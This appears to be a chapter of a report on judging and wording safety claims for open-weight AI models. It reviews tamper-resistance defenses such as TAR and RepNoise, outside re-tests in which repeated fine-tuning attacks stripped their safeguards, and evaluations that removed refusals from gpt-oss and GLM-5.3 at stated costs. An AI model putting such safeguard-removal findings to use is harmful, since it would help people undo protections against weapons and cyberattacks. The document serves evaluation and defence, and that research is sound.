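The first stage of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is an ordinary unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representations of text on a dangerous subject. The second stage tries to make the effect last by training the model against simulated attacks. In the version that protects against biological weapons, the developers run 750 rounds of this training. In each round, they simulate attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps, then measure how the attacked model handles dangerous text. They then adjust the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked model more uncertain about that text.

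In symbols, they look for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a · (average of D(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + b · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. D is small when the attacked model is uncertain about dangerous text, and R is small when the model before the attack still does well on everything else. The numbers a and b set the balance between D and R.

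The choice of D mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model's errors, the simulated attacker struggled for a few steps and then recovered. The simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps when they rewarded the model's uncertainty instead, but a real attacker can take more than 64 steps.

In the first version of their paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they changed "thousands of steps" in the abstract to "hundreds of steps" and reported tests against 26 attacks, which use 500 steps by default. On the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, a model protected with their method, TAR, scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. A model protected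 with the unlearning method RMU went from 31.2% to 64.9%.

The TAR paper reports that the method lowered accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and that its resistance to one common, cheap type of fine-tuning varied. A second version, meant to protect refusals instead of restricting knowledge, was much less effective. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

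RepNoise protects refusals without simulating an attacker. It fine-tunes the model to minimize a sum with three terms:

loss = (error on harmless text) + α · (distance of harmful representations from random noise) − β · (error on harmful text)

The first term preserves ordinary abilities, the second pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text toward noise, and the third makes harmful answers less likely. Rosati and colleagues expected the method to work only if it changed the whole model, not just the layers nearest the output. To test this, they repeated the training with the earliest layers frozen, and the protection disappeared.

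To test RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three strengths and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. With the largest set of examples, the score of the undefended model, a chat version of Llama 2, rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score reached 0.12 or 0.13. The RepNoise model's results on general tests barely changed, and it learned harmless tasks about as well as the original.

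The RepNoise paper warns that stronger attacks, more data, or harmful questions from an unfamiliar dataset could defeat the method. It also says defenders are unlikely to have examples that closely match an attacker's. This is a serious limit because the attacker chooses which examples to use. A footnote states that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

### Running the same attacks again

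Qi and colleagues chose to re-test TAR and RepNoise partly because both teams had clearly described their threat models and failure conditions. For the re-tests, Qi and colleagues used the published weights and started with the developers' own code and attacks.

Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise's advantage was statistically significant. But the RepNoise code fed the fine-tuning examples to the model in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result, and no significance test could detect variation between runs. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two stronger of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

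They found much the same with TAR. Before any attack, the model's biology accuracy was about 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three re-tested attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-tests, each of the three attacks raised it above 60% in the best of five runs.

The developers had not misreported anything. Their figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, and turning off the shuffling reproduced the original RepNoise results. But results varied widely between runs, and in both cases the developers' single run had produced a favorable one.

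The results also depended on other details of the tests. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' fine-tuning code with a widely used alternative, the same attacks generally became more reliable. After looking into why some attacks failed, they made a small change to the training schedule, and an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed then worked consistently. This was an adaptive evaluation, meaning a test aimed at the particular safeguard. Question format mattered too, since an early version of TAR revealed much more of its knowledge in ordinary conversation than on the standard test.

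They also measured how much TAR had degraded the model. The table compares the original Llama 3 8B Instruct with the second published version of TAR, before any attack.

| Test | Original | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Academic multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
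| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured lost knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the loss looks tolerable. But when the model had to write out its reasoning, it often produced nonsense. It also garbled its answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

The last two rows make it hard to call the TAR model safer, because they show that it became more willing to fulfill harmful requests in general. The new training may have overwritten some of its refusals. A claim limited to knowledge of biological weapons could still be true, but a buyer who read only that the model had "tamper-resistant safeguards" would not expect it to refuse harmful requests less often than the original.

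### One attempt or five

A developer who runs an attack once learns what happened once, whereas an attacker can run it repeatedly and keep the best result. Suppose, as an illustration, that an attack succeeds with probability 0.3. A developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail and concluding that the safeguard held. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 1 − 0.168 ≈ 0.83

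On average, an attacker would need between three and four attempts. At the illustrative price of $14 for each, that is less than $50.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognize a success. The second assumption is easy to satisfy with an open-weight model, because the attacker can test each altered copy privately for as long as necessary.

Even five failures in a row are weak evidence. By the same method used to put an upper bound on a refusal failure rate, they are compatible with an attack that works up to 45% of the time. To bring that bound below 5%, a developer would need 59 failed runs and no successes. Few developers will pay for that many, but readers can at least weigh the claim that "the attack failed in all five runs".

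### What an average hides

In a second illustration, a developer tries 28 attacks. In 26 of them, the model's accuracy stays at 25%, the level of guessing. The other two restore it to 60%. The average is

(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) ÷ 28 = 27.5%

An attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked, but someone who sees only the average would think that the safeguard had held almost perfectly. The developer could even improve the average by adding attacks that fail. Adding ten would lower it to 26.8% without making the safeguard any harder to remove.

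The illustration resembles the first version of the TAR paper, whose main table gave average results over 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues note that 20 of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology dataset. Only two used the low-compute type of fine-tuning that largely broke TAR. The TAR paper reported those two results, but they had little weight in the average.

The later average of 35.2% is also hard to interpret by itself, because very different results could produce it. All 26 attacks might have raised accuracy by about seven points, which would be a good result for a defender, or five attacks might have reached 65% while the other 21 had no effect, which would be a failure. Tamirisa and colleagues published a chart of the individual attacks that gives more detail, but each entry is an average of three runs.

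An average result may suit a claim about accidental damage, if the attacks in the test resemble what ordinary users do. For a claim about deliberate attackers, the developer should report the worst-case result and the number of attempts made.

### A systematic search for the worst case

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to measure worst cases in the same way for many models. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result, making more than 7,500 trials in total. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is.

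An attack can also damage a model's general abilities. When no limit was set on this damage, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a high harmfulness score, but the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with any request yet be of little practical use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted a result only if the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on that test.

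Even with this cap, every model's worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defenses. TAR did best of these, with a worst case 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Since the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, part of TAR's advantage may be that it writes worse answers about everything.

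The team also applied each of seven published defenses to three models, using the default settings from the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

These results are for safeguards that rely on refusal, so they do not show how well data filtering resists tampering. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters. In a few trials with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, harmfulness after tampering reached 0.86 to 0.93, so larger models seem no safer against tampering.

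The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, is less precise than the research. It describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models and reports that people can strip away their protections "with alarming ease". Five of the 21 were the specially defended research versions of a single model. Several others had only been pretrained, so they had few refusals to lose, and Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering. It is therefore accurate to write "All 21 models scored above 0.74 after tampering", but not "All 21 had working safeguards that we removed". Saad Hossain, who led the study, was more careful in the same announcement, saying that current defenses "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model stays safe.

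### Why outside testers find less resistance

Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, according to Casper and colleagues. As far as they know, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most.

The comparison exaggerates the gap by mixing units. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only about 300 steps. Hossain and colleagues, who include Casper, restate both sides in steps, which makes the gap look much larger. For TAR, the gap is real in either unit, because its developers originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and three of their own 1,000-step attacks later succeeded.

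One likely cause is the way developers build defenses. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed many of their test attacks early in the project and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions. This is good practice, and better than testing against one attack. But each time a developer improves a defense until it withstands a set of attacks, those attacks become a weaker test of how well the defense will withstand others. An outside team uses attacks that did not influence the design and has more reason to keep looking for one that works.

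Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found that each is designed for a limited kind of attacker. Some keep refusals stable under small changes to the weights or internal activity. Others disrupt the representations the model has when the defense is applied, as RepNoise does, or train the model against a short simulated attack, as TAR does. A few try to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Once the weights are public, nothing holds an attacker to these limits, and enough further training may move the model outside the region the defense was designed for.

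The developer cannot solve this just by training for longer, because the developer has to commit to one set of weights, and the attacker can then examine them and choose a budget.

To test the explanation, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defenses to four models and continued the same attack for all 3,375 steps at three strengths. In all 72 combinations, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest strength, the defenses made almost no difference by the end. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

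Some defenses held up better than others. One called VAA kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout, at all three strengths. But VAA also lowered Zephyr's general ability score before the attack to 0.425, compared with 0.664 without a defense. In some other combinations, the model became more harmful but lost much of its ability, which would be a partial success for the defender.

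The smallest of the 72 increases was 0.022, which could be chance because each combination was run only once, so "all 72" is less decisive than it sounds. The experiment also did not include RepNoise or TAR. Still, the average increase is large, and the attack was not adapted to any of the defenses, so the results probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

Safeguards that resist fine-tuning may also fail against other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning can fail under attacks that require fewer resources and no training.

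Defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs (often images) altered slightly so that a model misreads them, have had a similar problem. Qi and colleagues observe that after a decade of work, other researchers still regularly break published defenses with small adaptations of known attacks. Those attackers usually have to keep their changes to an image almost invisible, but someone who holds a model's weights can change all of them by any amount. There is therefore little reason to expect defenses for open-weight models to be harder to break.

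Developers can also borrow a check from the older field. Zloczower and colleagues cite its advice to plot an attack's success against the effort put into it and to confirm that doubling the effort doesn't make the attack more successful. If harmfulness is still rising when a test ends after 500 steps, the result depends more on when the tester stopped than on the strength of the safeguard.

### What limited resistance is worth

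Defenders can reply that no safeguard lasts forever, and that making one take more money and work to remove is still valuable. Qi and colleagues agree that TAR and RepNoise may do this in some cases. Someone can remove a safeguard on impulse if it costs $10, but most people won't if it takes $10,000 and a month of specialist work.

But one person can alter a model and share it with everyone. How much this matters probably depends on how many people want the alteration. Thousands of people want models that never refuse, so somebody is likely to make one and upload it. Far fewer want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and those who do may prefer not to advertise it. Making tampering harder might therefore protect a narrow safeguard against weapons more than it protects refusals in general.

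Some defenses may also help against accidents. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, which is closer to what might happen when a business fine-tunes a model on carelessly collected text. After they tuned a defense called Booster against this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the defenses they tuned. The claim "Booster protects this model against brief fine-tuning on slightly contaminated data" could therefore be true, but saying that Booster makes the model "tamper-resistant" would mislead almost every reader.

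Claims that safeguards resist accidental weakening also need outside tests. Rosati and colleagues reported that RepNoise could withstand fine-tuning on harmless data, but it largely failed when Qi and colleagues tested it with 100 harmless examples, chosen because such data was known to weaken safeguards.

A claim of resistance should describe the attack in the past tense and include its cost, the worst result and what the safeguard did to the rest of the model. For the published TAR model, the outside tests support this:

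"Researchers ran three fine-tuning attacks on this model, five times each, for 1,000 steps per run. The best run of each attack raised the model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions from about 25% to more than 60%. The safeguard reduced the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 74% to 5%."

Nobody who had read that would go on to call the safeguard tamper-resistant. VAA's result on Zephyr supports a more favorable statement:

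"We fine-tuned this model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, once at each of three strengths. Its harmfulness score never rose above 0.07 out of 1. We have not tried longer attacks or other kinds of attack. The model averages 43% on four tests of general ability, compared with 66% for the model without this safeguard."

A developer could add the hours and the price so that officials unfamiliar with training steps can also judge the claim. Calling the model just "tamper-resistant" would leave out the limits of the test and the loss of about a third of the model's measured ability.

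## Claims that a model is low-risk even after modification

A developer can concede that its safeguards will fail and still defend publishing the weights by arguing that the model is too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, or that people who want such help can already get it elsewhere. Breaking the safeguards refutes neither argument, because they depend on what the model can do at its most dangerous and on what the developer compares it with.

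### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses, judged against a fixed level of harm. Marginal risk is the amount that releasing the model adds to the risk from everything already available. Nobody can measure either one directly, so developers usually test dangerous abilities and treat the scores as a stand-in:

absolute claim: C(modified model) < T

marginal claim: C(modified model) − C(best alternative) is small

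C is the score after the most effective modification, and T is the score at which serious harm becomes plausible.

Suppose a modified model scores 60 on a test of dangerous capabilities. It adds 2 points over the best open-weight model already available, which scores 58, and 40 points over a person with a search engine, who scores 20. It adds nothing over a hosted model that scores 75. A claim of "minimal marginal risk" therefore means very little until the developer names the alternative used for comparison.

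The right alternative for comparison is whatever the attacker could otherwise use. A hosted model that refuses the request and closes the attacker's account is a poor substitute for a downloaded one that does neither. How much a model adds also depends on the attacker's skill. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos models were finding. A similar model would add little for those researchers but might add a lot for someone who could not find the flaws alone.

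### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made both kinds of claim when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Refusal rates describe only the released version, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. The company then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that involve finding hidden text. OpenAI did not publish the retrained weights.

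The absolute question was whether either version reached the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had judged its hosted model o3 below that level, so o3 served as a reference point. For the marginal question, Wallace and colleagues used three open-weight models.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
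|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge about biological threats | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting real laboratory work | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
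| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because an existing open model already came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release.

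The other open models did not get the same retraining as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion about marginal risk fairly cautious in that respect. But Wallace and colleagues also call the risk "minimal marginal risk", which fits poorly with a clear lead on one of the four main biology tests. Their other description, that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability, fits better. Neither description applies to hacking, where they compared gpt-oss only with o3.

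The absolute conclusion is harder to check because it depends on where the threshold for High is set. METR (2025), an evaluation non-profit that reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA, although o3 also scored below the experts on the newer troubleshooting test.

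METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. Those six asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA for errors, train on more material like it, show whether more computing at answer time raised the scores, describe the attacker more clearly, give figures that separated refusal from inability, and state the criteria for High. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones and partly addressed the one about criteria. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check whether the reported scores fall below them.

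OpenAI could accurately write "METR reviewed our method" but not "METR approved the release," because METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its post. METR reports that it removed one comparison with a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, and that this did not change its conclusions.

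### What the study assumed

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This is a much more demanding threat model than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but it still leaves out others, such as the biology start-up in METR's example, which heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

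The training data was small and had gaps. For example, the hacking puzzles included no real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of pretraining. The model worked with a basic browser or terminal, although other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several agents. Most of the tests were harmless proxies for difficult steps in an attack, so they could not show whether anyone would complete the whole attack.

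For these reasons, the study's "worst case" is a lower bound on the true worst case. If OpenAI raised a score to a certain level, an attacker with the same resources could presumably do so too, and a better method might raise it further. OpenAI's effort is still good evidence because the company used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. It supports the claim that a serious attempt in 2025 left gpt-oss-120b at or below o3's level on nearly all the tests, but not the claim that nobody can make the model dangerous.

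### The safety gap

Before retraining, gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this kind of difference the safety gap. They define it as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Ideally, they would measure these capabilities with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They multiply two simpler measures instead:

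effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests fulfilled × accuracy on WMDP

A model that answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly and fulfils 10% of dangerous requests has an effective dangerous capability of 0.07. If it fulfils 90% after someone removes its safeguards, the figure rises to 0.63, and the safety gap is 0.56.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. In larger models, effective dangerous capability in biology was higher after the safeguards were removed, and the gap between capability before and after removal was wider. This is probably because larger models know more, while refusal training keeps the initial measurement low at every size. If a developer reports the same refusal rate for a small model and a large one, the large one may therefore still be much more dangerous once its safeguards are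 removed.

A small gap between a model's scores before and after its refusals are removed does not necessarily mean the model is low-risk. The original gpt-oss never refused on OpenAI's hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not have changed those scores. Better refusal training can also widen the gap by lowering the first score, without making the modified model any more dangerous. The score after removal is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to release a model. It is still a rough proxy for risk, since a model that fulfils every request but guesses on WMDP would score 0.25.

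### How these claims go out of date

In OpenAI's study, many of gpt-oss's failures at hacking had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Better software around the model might correct some of this without retraining. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought a well-funded attacker searching published code might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Searching published code this way becomes more practical as computing gets cheaper.

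Later training methods can also draw more capability out of a model. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai said that its model's cyber abilities emerged during post-training, the stage after pretraining. If post-training can add that much, someone with newer methods might get more out of an older model than its developer did.

The baseline for marginal risk changes even faster. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. NIST reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken it at building exploits by late July. GLM-5.3 followed in August. A claim that a model is "no more capable than the best open model" would have allowed a different level of danger in each of those months.

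Open models are also getting closer to hosted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and another leading open model matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of the research group Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different index.

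Marginal claims become easier to defend over time, while absolute claims become harder to defend. Whatever gpt-oss added to the available biological help in August 2025, it probably adds less now that stronger open models exist. But attackers have also had more time to work on it and have better tools.

### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay. In Anthropic's September 2026 publication *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compare the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders. They report that both models are strong at building complete exploits on their own. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They conclude that the release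 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, while also benefiting defenders.

According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The gap is about 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least 4.6 points, so the results are too close to show that either model is better on this test.

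On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, Mythos Preview at six and GLM-5.2 at none. Anthropic treats the rise from zero as crossing a threshold. But four successes are not many, and if the two GLM models were equally capable, the newer one would still get all four about one time in 16. In a separate, more persuasive trial, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day.

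Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, spending about $4,400 on computing. The share of clearly harmful requests the model refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200. Most misusers would not need to pay that, because altered copies were online within days of the release. The seven-figure budget in the gpt-oss study is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent, but it was meant to cover adding ability as well as removing refusals, and GLM-5.3 already had the ability.

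How much the release added still depends on what it is compared with. The table includes a result for Kimi K3 from the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also includes CAISI's results for GLM-5.3, which Vonk reports too.

| GLM-5.3 compared with | Result | How much the release seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, an open model from July | K3 gained full control on none of 41 ExploitBench tasks; GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts | A lot |
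| Claude Mythos Preview | 50 against 56 of 410 attempts | Little for the few people with access to Mythos Preview, a lot for others |
| The best US model, safeguards off | 61.1% against 100% on ExploitBench, with partial credit | Nothing for anyone who has that model |

An attacker can download Kimi K3 but cannot normally get a leading US model with its safeguards off. The first row is therefore the most relevant for judging marginal risk, although different teams ran the two tests.

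Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it does not publish its own weights and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. That is a good reason to look for other testers. CAISI, which has no such interest, also called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best US models.

Anthropic's wording goes further than its evidence in one place, where Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The unaltered model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, so "with safeguards that simple techniques usually defeated" would be more accurate. According to Axios, Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publishing the weights.

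A high test score also doesn't establish that a model has caused harm. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the evidence so far weakens the case for banning open models. By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

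### Small steps that add up

Suppose the best open model scores 20 on a test of dangerous ability, serious harm becomes plausible at 50, and each new release adds 4 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more capable than what is already available. After eight releases the score is 52, which is past the point where serious harm becomes plausible, even though no single increase looked large enough to stop a release.

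Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk even if no single release raised it sharply.

The eighth developer can reasonably answer that withholding a model does very little if an equivalent one is already available to download. A model that scores 48 is already on thousands of computers, so withholding one that scores 52 denies attackers only 4 points, and a competitor may publish something similar next month.

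Pointing to an equivalent model is a much weaker answer if that model is only expected, or if it exists only as a hosted model with working safeguards. Whoever publishes first can't give that answer either. GLM-5.3 outperformed other open models on the exploit tests, so Z.ai could not have pointed to an open equivalent.

Even a few months' delay can help. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A delay probably helps less against biological threats, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than patching software.

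A government looking at all eight releases may be right that the total increase in risk is unacceptable, even if the eighth developer is also right that its own decision hardly matters. A developer can inform both decisions by reporting an absolute threshold and comparing its model with an old baseline as well as the current one. For example, "Four points above the best open model today, and 32 above the best one two years ago" would show the accumulated change.

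### Wording with a budget, a baseline and a date

"Low-risk even if modified" leaves out who modifies the model, what it is compared with and when. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's study supports a statement like this:

"In August 2025 we retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. We used our own training methods and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. The retrained model scored below our hosted model o3 on professional hacking challenges and on three of four main biology tests, and one point above o3 on the fourth. It was clearly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on one biology test and close to at least one of them on the others. We did not retrain those models or compare their hacking abilities. We did not restore the hazardous documents we had filtered out of the training data, and we used only simple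 tools. Better data, tools or training methods could produce higher scores."

A launch post needs something shorter: "In August 2025, we retrained this model to simulate an attacker with a seven-figure budget, and it scored at or below o3's level on most of our biology and hacking tests."

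## How to word and qualify a safety claim

A launch post may have room for only one sentence about safety, and existing standards offer developers little help in writing it. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluating AI systems but excluded the testing of safeguards. Other published advice covers parts of the problem, but the remaining gaps need new norms. Those proposed below draw on the cases in the earlier sections.

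### What published advice covers

After re-testing the safeguards TAR and RepNoise, Qi and colleagues made three recommendations. Developers should state whether a safeguard is supposed to withstand harmless modifications, a limited set of attacks or any attack. A claim that a safeguard resists attackers needs adaptive evaluations, which testers can design more easily if they know how the safeguard works. Evaluations should also be standardized and comprehensive, with repeated runs, several measures of safety and a wide check for damage to the model's other abilities.

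These recommendations are mainly about testing, while Chae and colleagues deal with the document itself. Their safety card for open-weight models favors "operational" disclosures, which readers can check, over declarations about principles such as fairness. For example, the card has separate rows for direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation, and jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get past refusals). In each row, the developer describes what the model did and gives the number of prompts, the judge and the date. Other fields cover the least effort that bypassed the safeguards, the tests the developer did not run, and any other models whose outputs shaped the released model.

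Parts of the card fall short of its own principle. It includes tick boxes such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", which a developer could tick regardless of how many attempts it had tested. It also makes safety benchmark results optional, because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative. That may be reasonable for a developer that makes no performance claims, but one that writes "resists" should have to give the numbers.

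*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a reader can give a report full, half or no credit on each. The criteria cover the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty. Information earns credit only if it appears in the report itself, so a link to another paper is not enough.

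Under the standard, developers should also say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one example, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill and would call for more tests.

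STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a clear account of a badly designed test could earn full credit. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They wrote it for benchmarks and caution that meeting it is not sufficient for red-teaming.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a "model report" that a company submits to the EU's AI Office before releasing one of the most capable models. The company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling is a good idea because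 a company could otherwise pick flattering samples.

Few readers of model cards will benefit directly. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may also comply with the law in other ways. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

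The table lists the main norms and where each comes from.

| Norm | Basis |
|---|---|
| State which modifications the safeguard should withstand | Qi and colleagues |
| Design attacks against the safeguard and repeat them | Qi and colleagues |
| Report what the model did, in terms readers can check | Chae and colleagues |
| Say which result would count against the claim, ideally before testing | McCaslin and colleagues |
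| List the conditions under which the claim would stop holding | European Commission |
| Date every change to the report and explain it | European Commission |
| Re-test derivative models and update their cards | Chae and colleagues |
| Choose the verb according to the evidence | New proposal |
| Put the worst result and the number of attempts in the claim itself | New proposal, building on Qi and colleagues |
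| Claim no more in the headline than in the card | New proposal |
| Give the claim an expiry date | New proposal |

### Matching the verb to the evidence

None of these sources ties particular words to particular evidence. The table below is a proposal for doing so.

| Wording | Evidence the developer needs | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "trained to refuse" | A description of the training | How often the model refuses |
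| "suppressed" | Low scores in several formats and languages, and under prompts designed against the method | Whether the knowledge is still in the weights |
| "filtered before training" | The share of documents filtered out at each stage, and an estimate of how many the filter missed | Whether the model learned the subject from other documents |
| "resisted these modifications up to this cost" | Repeated adaptive attacks of each named kind, with the worst result | Other kinds of modification and larger budgets |
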